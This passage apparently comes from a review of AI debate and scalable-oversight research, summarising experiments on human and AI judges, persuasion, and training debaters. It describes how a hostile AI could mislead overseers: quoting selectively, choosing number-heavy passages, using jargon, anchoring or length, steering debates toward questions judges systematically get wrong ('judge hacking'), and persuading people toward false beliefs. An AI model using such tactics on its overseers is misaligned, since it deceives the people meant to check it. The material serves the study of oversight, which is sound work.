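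A hostile AI could leave out the other results and quote whatever was most misleading. For example, one of the claims that Warren and colleagues used came from an internet meme, which quoted a professor as writing that a windmill might never generate as much energy as it took to build. The original passage said this about badly placed windmills and added that one on a good site could generate that much in three years or less. Because the researchers had hidden the sources, participants also tended to trust documents that contained statistics. An AI could exploit this by choosing passages full of numbers.

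People in laboratory games don't allow enough for the way an interested party selects evidence, so evidence from a hostile AI would probably mislead many people if they saw it without an explanation. Leaving out the explanation might even make the deception harder to notice, because people couldn't catch the AI contradicting itself or misreading a quotation. But a capable AI could write an explanation with no visible mistakes. To test whether explanations help people or mislead them further, researchers could have an AI choose real passages in support of a wrong answer, then show some people only the passages and others the passages with the AI's explanation. A third group could see passages chosen by a neutral search program.

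### A trial of small checks and evidence on request

These experiments vary what people see but let them decide how to organize their checking. Zhang and colleagues propose a trial to test whether people do better when they check a claim in small parts, and whether it helps if they can ask for evidence as they go.

Suppose an AI's case for opening the bridge to trucks has twelve steps and rests on forty passages from the engineering report. Researchers would randomly assign people within each level of expertise to three groups. The first group would review the whole case at once. The second would check it step by step, with a fixed, indexed set of passages. The third would check the same steps but request the passages they wanted from the same forty. All three groups would have the same tools and the same total time, including time spent choosing questions and finding passages.

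Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of splitting the review into small checks, and comparing the second and third would isolate the effect of supplying evidence on request. A trial with only the first and third groups couldn't separate these effects, so a benefit that seemed to come from talking to the AI might come entirely from the smaller checks. Requesting evidence could also make people worse at checking, because it leaves them less time to do it.

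Zhang and colleagues would mainly measure the trade-off between wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting claims as people do more checks in the same total time. They would also record every check, to see whether the AI failed to supply usable evidence or a person had the evidence and made a mistake. Better displays or tools might fix people's mistakes but not a lack of usable evidence.

Nobody appears to have run the trial. It would need about 430 independent reviews of false claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 5% and a 10% rate of accepting those claims.

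The proposed design would also not address hostile selection, because the second and third groups draw on the same pool of evidence. Both groups can find the engineer's remark about cold weather only if the forty passages include it. Researchers could change this by letting a hostile AI choose the second group's fixed passages while the third group could request any page of the report. That version would measure whether asking questions helps people find what the AI left out, but it would no longer separate that benefit from the effect of having more evidence available.

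## How do people's own beliefs affect whether they catch a wrong answer?

People who check a claim often already have an opinion about it, and sometimes about the AI that made it. If 70% of judges reject a false claim after a debate, the debate may have persuaded them, or they may have known before it that the claim was false. Experiments with hidden stories mostly avoid this problem, since few people have opinions about a story they haven't read. But the bridge official may believe that old bridges are dangerous, or that the AI is nearly always right.

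Researchers can ask judges for an answer before and after a debate, but the change in accuracy can mislead because it depends partly on how many judges were right at first. If a debate confused everyone so much that they tossed a coin between two answers, a group that started at 40% accuracy would rise to about 50%, and a group that started at 60% would fall to about 50%. Researchers therefore learn more from how many of the judges who were wrong at first switched, and how many of those who were right did.

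### Judges with strong views about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, researchers screened 650 people online and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued with citations, either as two debaters or as one consultant that defended the wrong answer about half the time. Judges could ask questions under both protocols and completed 448 sessions of each.

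| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The paper's abstract reports debate's benefit as the final gap between debate and consultancy, which was 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptical ones. Debate itself improved both groups by about 7 points, and the gap is wider for mainstream judges because consultancy made them worse. The skeptics' gap was not significant (*p* = 0.2), and neither was the difference between the two groups' gaps once the researchers allowed for each person having judged several claims (*p* = 0.13).

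The two groups started out about equally accurate, so general views about COVID-19 poorly predicted who would get a particular claim right. Someone can believe that masks work without knowing whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. A judge's first answer to the claim itself mattered much more, as the consultancy sessions show.

| Consultant's answer | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
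|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 90% |
| Right | Wrong | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | Right | 140 | 49% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 19% |

When the consultant defended a wrong answer that the judge already believed, the judge accepted it 81% of the time. Judges who started with the right answer still gave it up 51% of the time. Overall, judges accepted 84% of the consultant's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones.

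The judges' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability that an answer was right and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. Always saying 50% would score 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debates, at 0.231, but worse after consultancies, at 0.335.

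The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change to the experiment with people. Across the two topics, it reports a 4 to 10 point advantage for debate over consultancy.

### Judges who started out wrong about technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, covers ten scientific and technological developments, such as controlled nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Most people know little about these topics, whereas most had followed the pandemic for years. Across five experiments, 507 people each made one judgment.

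Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements, each fitting one of the general ones, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research into them and gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both specific statements in a debate, or for one of them as a consultant. One debater defended the false statement by writing, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

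Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate (*p* = 0.028). It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who questioned a consultant instead, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers wanted about half of the judges to hold the wrong general belief, and where the sample was lopsided they randomly removed people from the larger group, so the starting level of 41.3% doesn't show how much the public knows about these subjects. They came close to half for the debates (45 of 92) but not for the consultancies (32 of 80), which is partly why the consultancy group started higher. With the same mix of beliefs as the consultancy group, the debate group would have gone from about 45% to 60%.

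Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among judges who started with the wrong general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who started with the right one. Neither change was statistically significant by itself. Even after a debate, most judges who started with the wrong general belief still chose the wrong specific statement.

The final accuracy of 57.6% is also not clearly better than tossing a coin, because it represents only 53 right answers out of 92. The rates of switching suggest that the debates unsettled people who had started out right as well as those who had started out wrong. The table shows these rates, calculated from the published results, for this experiment and for the mainstream judges of COVID-19 claims.

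| Judges | Protocol | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream | Debate | 43% | 13% |
| COVID-19, mainstream | Consultancy | 42% | 36% |
| Technology | Debate | 35% | 11% |
| Technology | Consultancy | 41% | 44% |

In the debates, judges who were wrong were more than three times as likely to switch as judges who were right. If the debates had only unsettled people, both groups would have switched about equally often, as they did in the technology consultancies.

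The table also shows that debate's advantage comes from judges who started with the right answer. A single consultant corrected about as many mistaken judges as a debate did, but it also talked many more people out of the right answer. This makes sense if people tend to follow whoever is speaking, since in a debate someone always defends the right answer.

However, the technology study's comparison between protocols is fairly weak. The gap in final accuracy, 57.6% against 48.8%, could easily be due to chance with groups this small. The judges also read finished debates but questioned the consultant live, and a debate contained about twice as much AI-written text. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

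Consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57% to 73% without making them more accurate. Debate raised it less, from 58% to 68%. After debates, judges' confidence was somewhat useful for predicting whether they were right. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate with others, judges were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when they were at least 75% confident.

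Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. The researchers suggest that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, but 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). They also argue that this group did about as well as the group that answered the same question twice, but with so few people, the true difference could be 13 points or more in either direction.

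### Combining several judges

People's answers were most accurate when combined by vote. The researchers sorted 216 judges from three of the experiments into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The members of a group never met, and the researchers used the answers they had already given as votes. A simple majority went from 43.1% right before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident judges got more weight, accuracy went from 45.8% to 65.3% (*p* = 0.028 for both increases). After the debate, weighted voting was therefore right in two more groups than a simple majority.

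Accuracy rose by 19 points for the groups but only 13 for their individual members. Majority voting amplifies the judges' tendency to be right or wrong. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Groups in which most members held the wrong general belief were right 44% of the time after the debate, even with weighted votes. Adding judges with the same mistaken belief would probably not help these groups.

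Group discussion did not help either. In one experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

### AI judges with and without assigned beliefs

AI judges have prior knowledge too, so using them may not avoid the bias found in human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, most models did well on the technology questions before they saw any debate, probably because the facts were in their training data.

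| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the drop for Gemma were significant. Some of the smaller models' trouble came from the order of the debaters rather than their arguments. Llama was right 83% of the time when the debater for the true statement came first, and 42% when that debater came second.

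The researchers instructed AI judges to hold either a right or a wrong general belief, so that some would start out wrong. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy barely changed, because it rose slightly with the right belief (91% to 93%) and fell with the wrong one (13% to 8%). The paper's title is too sweeping, because debate did correct some AI judges. The results are also hard to interpret, because the researchers told each model to answer from its assigned perspective but to revise it for strong enough reasons. A model that kept the wrong belief may only have been following instructions.

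Panels of AI judges were no more reliable with seven members than with three. Making three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 agree on an answer lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion helped only panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, whose accuracy rose from 58% to 64%.

The results for AI judges were more favorable in the COVID-19 experiment. When GPT-4o was given a persona with one participant's age, education, politics and COVID-19 views, it was right in 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the human participants and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The 78.5% comes from debates in which the debaters knew the persona; when they did not, the figure was 77.3%.

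These personas imitated the participants poorly. GPT-4o's verdicts matched people's in 66% of debates when it was given a persona and 68% when it wasn't. Two judges who were right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time, and made their mistakes independently, would agree about 61% of the time anyway. An AI judge of this kind may be useful because it is accurate, but its verdicts are weak evidence of which arguments would mislead a person.

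### When people know that the AI is usually right

The consultants in these two studies were wrong about half the time, so judges had no reason to defer to them. People who use an AI every day learn that it is usually right, and *Confirmation bias* is about how that knowledge affects their checking.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues found that people who could talk to an AI answered difficult questions better than either the people or the AI alone. They thought that people's questioning of the AI had contributed. In a reanalysis of 399 of these conversations, all about exam-style questions of fact, people who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one, and accuracy was highest when people asked nothing.

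One explanation is that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer to the rest. Suppose someone knows 20% of the answers and the AI is right 70% of the time, whatever the question. Together they would be right on

20% + 80% × 70% = 76%

of the questions, although the person never noticed a mistake in anything the AI said. If the AI were right 98% of the time, the person would add only 0.4 points. The reanalysis doesn't prove that people worked this way, since they may also have sent more messages about harder questions. The pattern did not appear in the part of the experiment that used long stories, where people had no knowledge of their own to draw on.

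The researchers then ran two experiments with questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could answer these questions unaided. In both experiments, the AI was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

In the first, 192 people recorded a guess, chatted freely with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the chat. Their first guesses were right 55% of the time. After the chat, people were right 73% of the time if they had read the arguments and 69% if they hadn't. Neither group was more accurate than the AI alone.

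The longer version of *Confirmation bias* reports that the arguments made people more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong (*p* < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this analysis. People who read both arguments moved less toward the AI's answer. Starting from 50% confidence in it, they would reach about 74%, compared with 83% for people who did not read the arguments. This caution is a disadvantage when the AI is right three times out of four, and the group with arguments was less well calibrated.

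Some successes also had little to do with good checking. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer to a question the AI had got wrong when the researchers asked it directly. In 20 of these, the AI gave the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several questions. People would find fewer contradictions if the AI were consistently wrong or good at deceiving them.

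The second experiment gave people far more time, with 106 freelancers each working through 48 questions over several weeks. They stated a probability for each question three times: at the start, after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and after researching the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half of the freelancers also received six AI-written suggestions for things to look up.

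The suggestions didn't help. People were right 73% of the time with them and 74% without. For questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

More worryingly, online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They moved further toward its right answers than its wrong ones, so the research had some value, but on average it didn't expose the mistakes. This happened even among later participants, who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Many people treated the absence of contrary evidence as support. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." That inference is sound only if the search would probably have turned up a contradiction, and a beginner reading about surgery for 20 minutes can easily miss one.

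The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that fits what one already believes. The experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation that websites a beginner could find seemed to support the wrong answers. Aslett and colleagues found that poor search results could seem to support false news. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have some people search before they see the AI's answer.

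In a small comparison group, ten people answered the same questions with web searches but no AI, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, did better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. People who saw GPT-4's answers had scores much closer to its own 75%. The comparison group is weak evidence because it was small and not part of the random assignment, but the pattern is what one would expect if seeing the AI's answer lowered the scores of the best researchers and raised those of the worst.

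### Why debate helped in some of these studies

The three sets of results are easier to reconcile when compared with the accuracy of someone who always agrees with the consultant. In the COVID-19 and technology studies, that person would be right about half of the time, and debate did better. In the two experiments with law, surgery and Lojban, they would be right 75% of the time, which is more than debate achieved in either the COVID-19 or the technology study.

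As with the hidden stories, consultancy would look better if the consultant were right more often. If the consultant had been right 75% of the time and judges of the COVID-19 claims had behaved the same way, the judges would have been right about 72% of the time, slightly more than the 70% for debate. But they would still have accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

The experiments also differed in the kind of prior belief people held. Judges of the COVID-19 and technology claims had opinions about the subject, and a debate gave them arguments for and against the claims. Participants in the other experiments knew little about the subject but had good reason to trust the AI. A debate with assigned positions hides which answer the AI would give on its own, so judges can't defer to it. That protects them from the AI's mistakes, but it also withholds useful evidence when the AI has a good record.

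The arguments also differed. GPT-4o cited sources on COVID-19, and the debaters in both of those studies had three rounds to answer each other. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, people read one argument for each side with no rebuttals, and then talked to a single AI. That experiment shows that such a limited debate gave no overall advantage over an AI that was right 75% of the time. A full debate might do better.

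The official would normally see the AI's recommendation first and know its record. When *Confirmation bias* appeared, its researchers knew of no published test with human judges in which any protocol had beaten a current AI that chose its own answer. The technology study doesn't provide one, because its consultant also argued for answers it was assigned.

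## How far do rhetoric and conversation sway a judge, apart from the evidence?

A debater can appeal to what a particular judge already believes, but some ways of presenting an argument might sway almost anyone. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four such ways in debates about detective stories.

### Manipulated debates with known culprits

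The researchers used four short mysteries. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect readers of the story had most often blamed. The judges saw only the debate, in which each side retold the facts that suited it, made its case, and then gave a rebuttal. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. The culprit's pointed heels have left marks in the bedroom carpet, but the innocent suspect, a colonel, is wearing a baggy suit with large pockets.

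The researchers then rewrote one side's case and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- Anchoring: the debater keeps returning to one fact from the opening and measures everything else against it.
- Fallacies: the debater uses a flawed form of argument, such as attacking an exaggerated version of the opponent's claim.
- Jargon: the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms.
- Length: the debater makes a longer case.

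They applied each manipulation to the true side and to the false side, in two versions per story. With one unaltered debate per story, this made 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned an extra $0.50 if they named the culprit.

Manipulating a speaker's argument shifted judges toward that speaker by an estimated 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, *p* = 0.002). This is half the difference between how often judges chose the first speaker when the researchers had manipulated that speaker's argument (66.9%) and when the researchers had manipulated the second speaker's (49.7%).

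Overall accuracy was 51–52% in both the manipulated and the unaltered debates, because the researchers helped the true side as often as the false one. If only dishonest debaters used these methods, accuracy would fall to about 43%.

### How much the result can support

The judges did no better than chance even when nobody had manipulated the debate, partly because the experiment was designed so that the false side always accused the suspect who had fooled the most readers. People with so little to help them decide are probably easier to sway than the judges in Khan and colleagues' study, who saw verified quotations and were right 88% of the time.

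The researchers also kept the other side's turns unchanged, so a debater whose position had just been exaggerated could not point this out. The experiment therefore left out the main protection that debate is supposed to offer. It shows that judges often don't notice these methods on their own, but they might do better in a debate with live replies.

The evidence for any single manipulation is weak, because only about 75 people judged each one.

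| Manipulation | Shift toward the manipulated side (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

None of these shifts is statistically significant, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Someone designing a debate protocol therefore can't tell from this study whether to ban jargon or limit length first. The longer arguments contained an additional reason with supporting facts, so some of their effect may come from judges responding reasonably to a fuller case. The other three manipulations average 7.8 points, so the overall result doesn't depend on length.

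Liu and colleagues also screened the debates by showing each one to six AI judges. They kept a debate only if at least one judge switched to the manipulated side and none switched away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate how much ordinary jargon or padding sways people. But an AI trying to win would also search for versions that sway the judge, and it could search much harder than the researchers did. Nobody trained these debaters to win, so the study doesn't show whether training would produce the same methods.

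It is also less clear how much a manipulation gains over an honest style. In the unaltered debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used a manipulation. The whole measured shift came from debates in which the second speaker used one. Only 72 judges assessed unaltered debates, so this pattern may be partly due to chance.

The paper also reports a large effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, and the first two may just have been easier. With only four stories, it is also uncertain whether the main result would hold for other stories, or for subjects like engineering.

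### Confidence and awareness gave little protection

Acting only when confident may not keep an official safe. Among the hidden-story judges of Khan and colleagues, confident verdicts on static debates were right 94% of the time. But among the detective-story judges, the 107 people who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Everyone else was also close to chance, so this doesn't mean that confidence made people worse, but their confidence was useless as a guide to which verdicts to trust. More confident judges were also slightly more likely to have chosen the manipulated side (*p* = 0.048).

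After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked judges whether either side had argued in a biased way. In the manipulated debates, 55% said they had noticed bias, compared with 49% in the unaltered ones. Only 30% could name the manipulated side, and only 11% could name the method. Judges who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it, or they may have called a debater biased because they had already decided against that debater. Judges who said they knew the method well were no better at identifying the manipulated side or resisting the manipulation.

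The details judges focused on may matter more. In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 people who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. Many of those who got it wrong had focused on the colonel's pockets. But paying attention to physical evidence didn't always protect people from being misled. Across all four stories, those who cited it still sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time.

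### Does conversation persuade more than a fixed text?

The detective-story judges could only read. An AI that talks to a judge can answer objections as they come up, and this seems to make it more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models tried to change the political opinions of 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation.

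Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation with the model. A message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them 3.6 points more. Conversation was therefore about 50% more persuasive than a message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

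However, the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and contained far more text than the messages, so the extra effect might come from the amount of information instead of the back-and-forth. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The study compared newer models with people, including 56 elite competitive debaters who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters.

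The AI's replies were also much longer, averaging 294 words, and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had since trained against it was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

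This suggests limiting how much an AI may write. The experiments with hidden stories already set the same limit for both debaters. Someone who questions an ordinary chatbot usually sets no limit, and may take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

### More claims, fewer of them accurate

Nobody can say how many of these people were misled, because most political opinions have no correct answer. But in the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the claims the AIs made, mostly with an AI whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81% of the claims were accurate.

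Of eight instructions given to the AIs, the most persuasive was to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim per conversation went with a gain of about 0.3 points. But the instruction to supply facts and evidence also made the AIs less accurate. When given it, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with fewer than 10 claims and 78% accuracy under the other instructions.

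Selecting replies for persuasiveness had a similar effect. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, other AIs wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one this model rated highest. For the open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In the conditions that the study estimates to be most persuasive, the AIs made 22 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 6 claims and 16%.

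The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The model seems to run out of accurate points and then add inaccurate ones. This fits the earlier finding that false news articles were no more persuasive than articles built from selected facts.

People barely noticed the errors either. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly people felt it had lied or made things up. A judge who can't check the claims therefore shouldn't expect to sense which ones are false.

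### Did truth have an advantage?

Questions with known answers allow a more direct test. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people ten quiz questions with two possible answers each and paid them for correct answers. While they worked, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person tried to persuade them to choose one of the answers, which was wrong half the time. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded.

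| Persuader | Followed toward the right answer | Followed toward the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid people | 85.1% | 35.4% |

People already knew many of the answers, which could explain the gap between 88.6% and 45.7% without truth being more persuasive. If someone working alone would get 71.5% right, they would pick the wrong answer 28.5% of the time without any persuasion, and Claude would have moved them about 17 points in each direction.

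Claude's lead over the human persuaders was larger for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for right ones (3.5), although there was less room for improvement on the right ones. Averaged over both kinds of advice, people were right 71.5% of the time with Claude and 74.9% with a human persuader, so the more persuasive adviser left them less accurate. Khan and colleagues also found that judges were less accurate with more persuasive single consultants, but more accurate with more persuasive debaters.

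The quiz researchers suggest that Claude did better because it expressed more conviction. The 2026 experiments on political opinions did not support that explanation, since the AI used fewer intensifying words than people did and was still more persuasive.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested whether truth has an advantage in persuasion. They asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o then argued for or against it. Everyone started near the middle of a 0–100 scale, so there was about as much room to move people toward the theory as away from it.

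| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 |

On average, the AI was not significantly more persuasive when arguing against a conspiracy theory than when arguing for one, unless the researchers told it to be accurate. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference. But very large shifts in belief were more often toward the truth. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for one. People also rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted a conspiracy theory, and their trust in AI rose more.

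The instruction to be accurate worked partly because the model failed to promote a theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Often it ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. When the failed conversations and a comparable group on the other side were removed, the gap between the effects shrank from 6.4 points to 3.2, which was still significant (*p* = 0.038). An AI trying to deceive its judge would ignore such an instruction and would not switch sides. The remaining 3.2 points are a better guide to what a rule against false statements might achieve if someone other than the AI enforced it.

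Such a rule would still let the AI choose which facts to present. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, an AI arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 8 to 13 points. The AI could emphasize suggestive facts and leave out their context.

Corrections worked well. After the model with its safeguards removed had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and another copy of the AI rebutted the false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 17.7 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But these participants knew which AI to distrust, whereas the judge in a debate hears both sides and has to work that out.

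### Random and systematic errors

In a debate, as in training, systematic errors do more damage than random ones. Suppose a debate comes down to one small question, and people answer such questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are random and independent, a majority of five people will be right 94% of the time. If everyone gets the same fifth of the questions wrong, even a majority of a thousand people will be right only 80% of the time. A dishonest debater who knows which questions those are can try to steer every debate toward one of them.

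Irving proposed a partial remedy in a 2025 post for the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction *ε* of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. As before, Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may now mark up to a fraction *ε* of questions as unreliable and replace the judge's answers to them with whatever he likes.

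If both AIs have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any such set of errors. Suppose *ε* is 1%. If her case depends on whether one load test is valid, Bob can mark that question and win, even if an engineer would have answered it correctly. He can't mark enough questions to win if her case rests on a wide range of them and most of the answers could change without affecting the conclusion. Like the theorists' other protocols for robust arguments, this one rejects true claims that depend on a single judgment.

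It is hard to decide what the 1% is a fraction of. If it is a fraction of all the questions people ordinarily answer, a debate about one bridge uses so few of them that Bob could mark every relevant question, and Alice could never win. The alternative is to count only the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge, but people may be wrong on far more than 1% of those, because the debaters may have learned to ask strange questions that confuse people. Irving's post describes this choice as an open problem.

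Bob also can't list every question he would mark. The post suggests questioning a saved copy of him instead, as in cross-examination. The judge can check that the copy doesn't mark too many questions by trying it on random ones. But the copy has to know in advance which questions will matter, and that could be very hard.

It is also unclear how to measure *ε* when nobody knows the right answers. A reply under the post suggests comparing people's answers with those of larger expert teams who take more time. That would reveal some errors, but not those the experts also make.

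### Would a jury help?

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) address the same danger in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a judge's predictable errors instead of by being right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarizes their paper as arguing that systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

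A jury must be diverse, because jurors who share a weakness are no better than a single judge. A dishonest debater can also look for questions that most of the jury gets wrong. Against such a debater, a jury helps only to the extent that these questions are hard to find or to bring into the debate.

AI judges from different developers may not be diverse enough for a jury of them to be much more accurate than one judge. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every possible three-judge jury from five leading small models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the strongest judges mostly made the same mistakes.

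In the screening of the detective debates, six AI judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI read an unaltered debate about a stolen school trophy, and five correctly named the culprit. When the researchers gave the false side more jargon, all six chose the innocent suspect. The researchers had selected debates for this kind of effect, so the result is weak evidence of how often juries fail. But a debater trained to win would also select for arguments that mislead judges in this way.

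People may differ from one another more than AI judges do. A jury for the bridge could include an engineer, who would notice misused technical terms, and someone who drives a truck across it every day. Known weaknesses also have simpler remedies than a jury. The town could give both AIs the same word limit and have half the jurors read the second speaker first. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies separately before they decide, but did not test whether this would have protected their own judges.

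## What happens when AIs are trained to convince a judge?

Most of the AI debaters described so far were not trained to win debates. Under the 2018 proposal, a model would practice in many thousands of debates and learn whatever wins, which might be finding better evidence or judge hacking.

### Why the judge is usually another AI

People can't provide enough judgments to train a model this way. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind post, that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (fragments of words), far too much for a person to judge quickly. They expect developers to use each generation of AI to judge the next, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results.

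Researchers usually pick a judge that is weaker than the model being trained, to imitate a person supervising a more capable AI. But such a judge may make different mistakes than a person would. The debates about new technology helped people but made some small AI judges less accurate. A judge may also rate arguments from its own model family more highly. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues noticed that judges from Google's Gemini family rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its abilities would suggest, and speculated that this bias was the reason.

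AI judges also tend to pick a side when they should leave a question open. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested four current models on 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The models read the evidence that annotators had collected for and against each claim, then answered "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" or "not enough information". The instructions included a detailed description of the "conflicting" label, a direction not to reduce such cases to one side, and three worked examples. The models still picked a side on 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims, depending on the model. With neutral instructions, they did so on 59% to 64%.

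One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. A panel of three older models read both parts and answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

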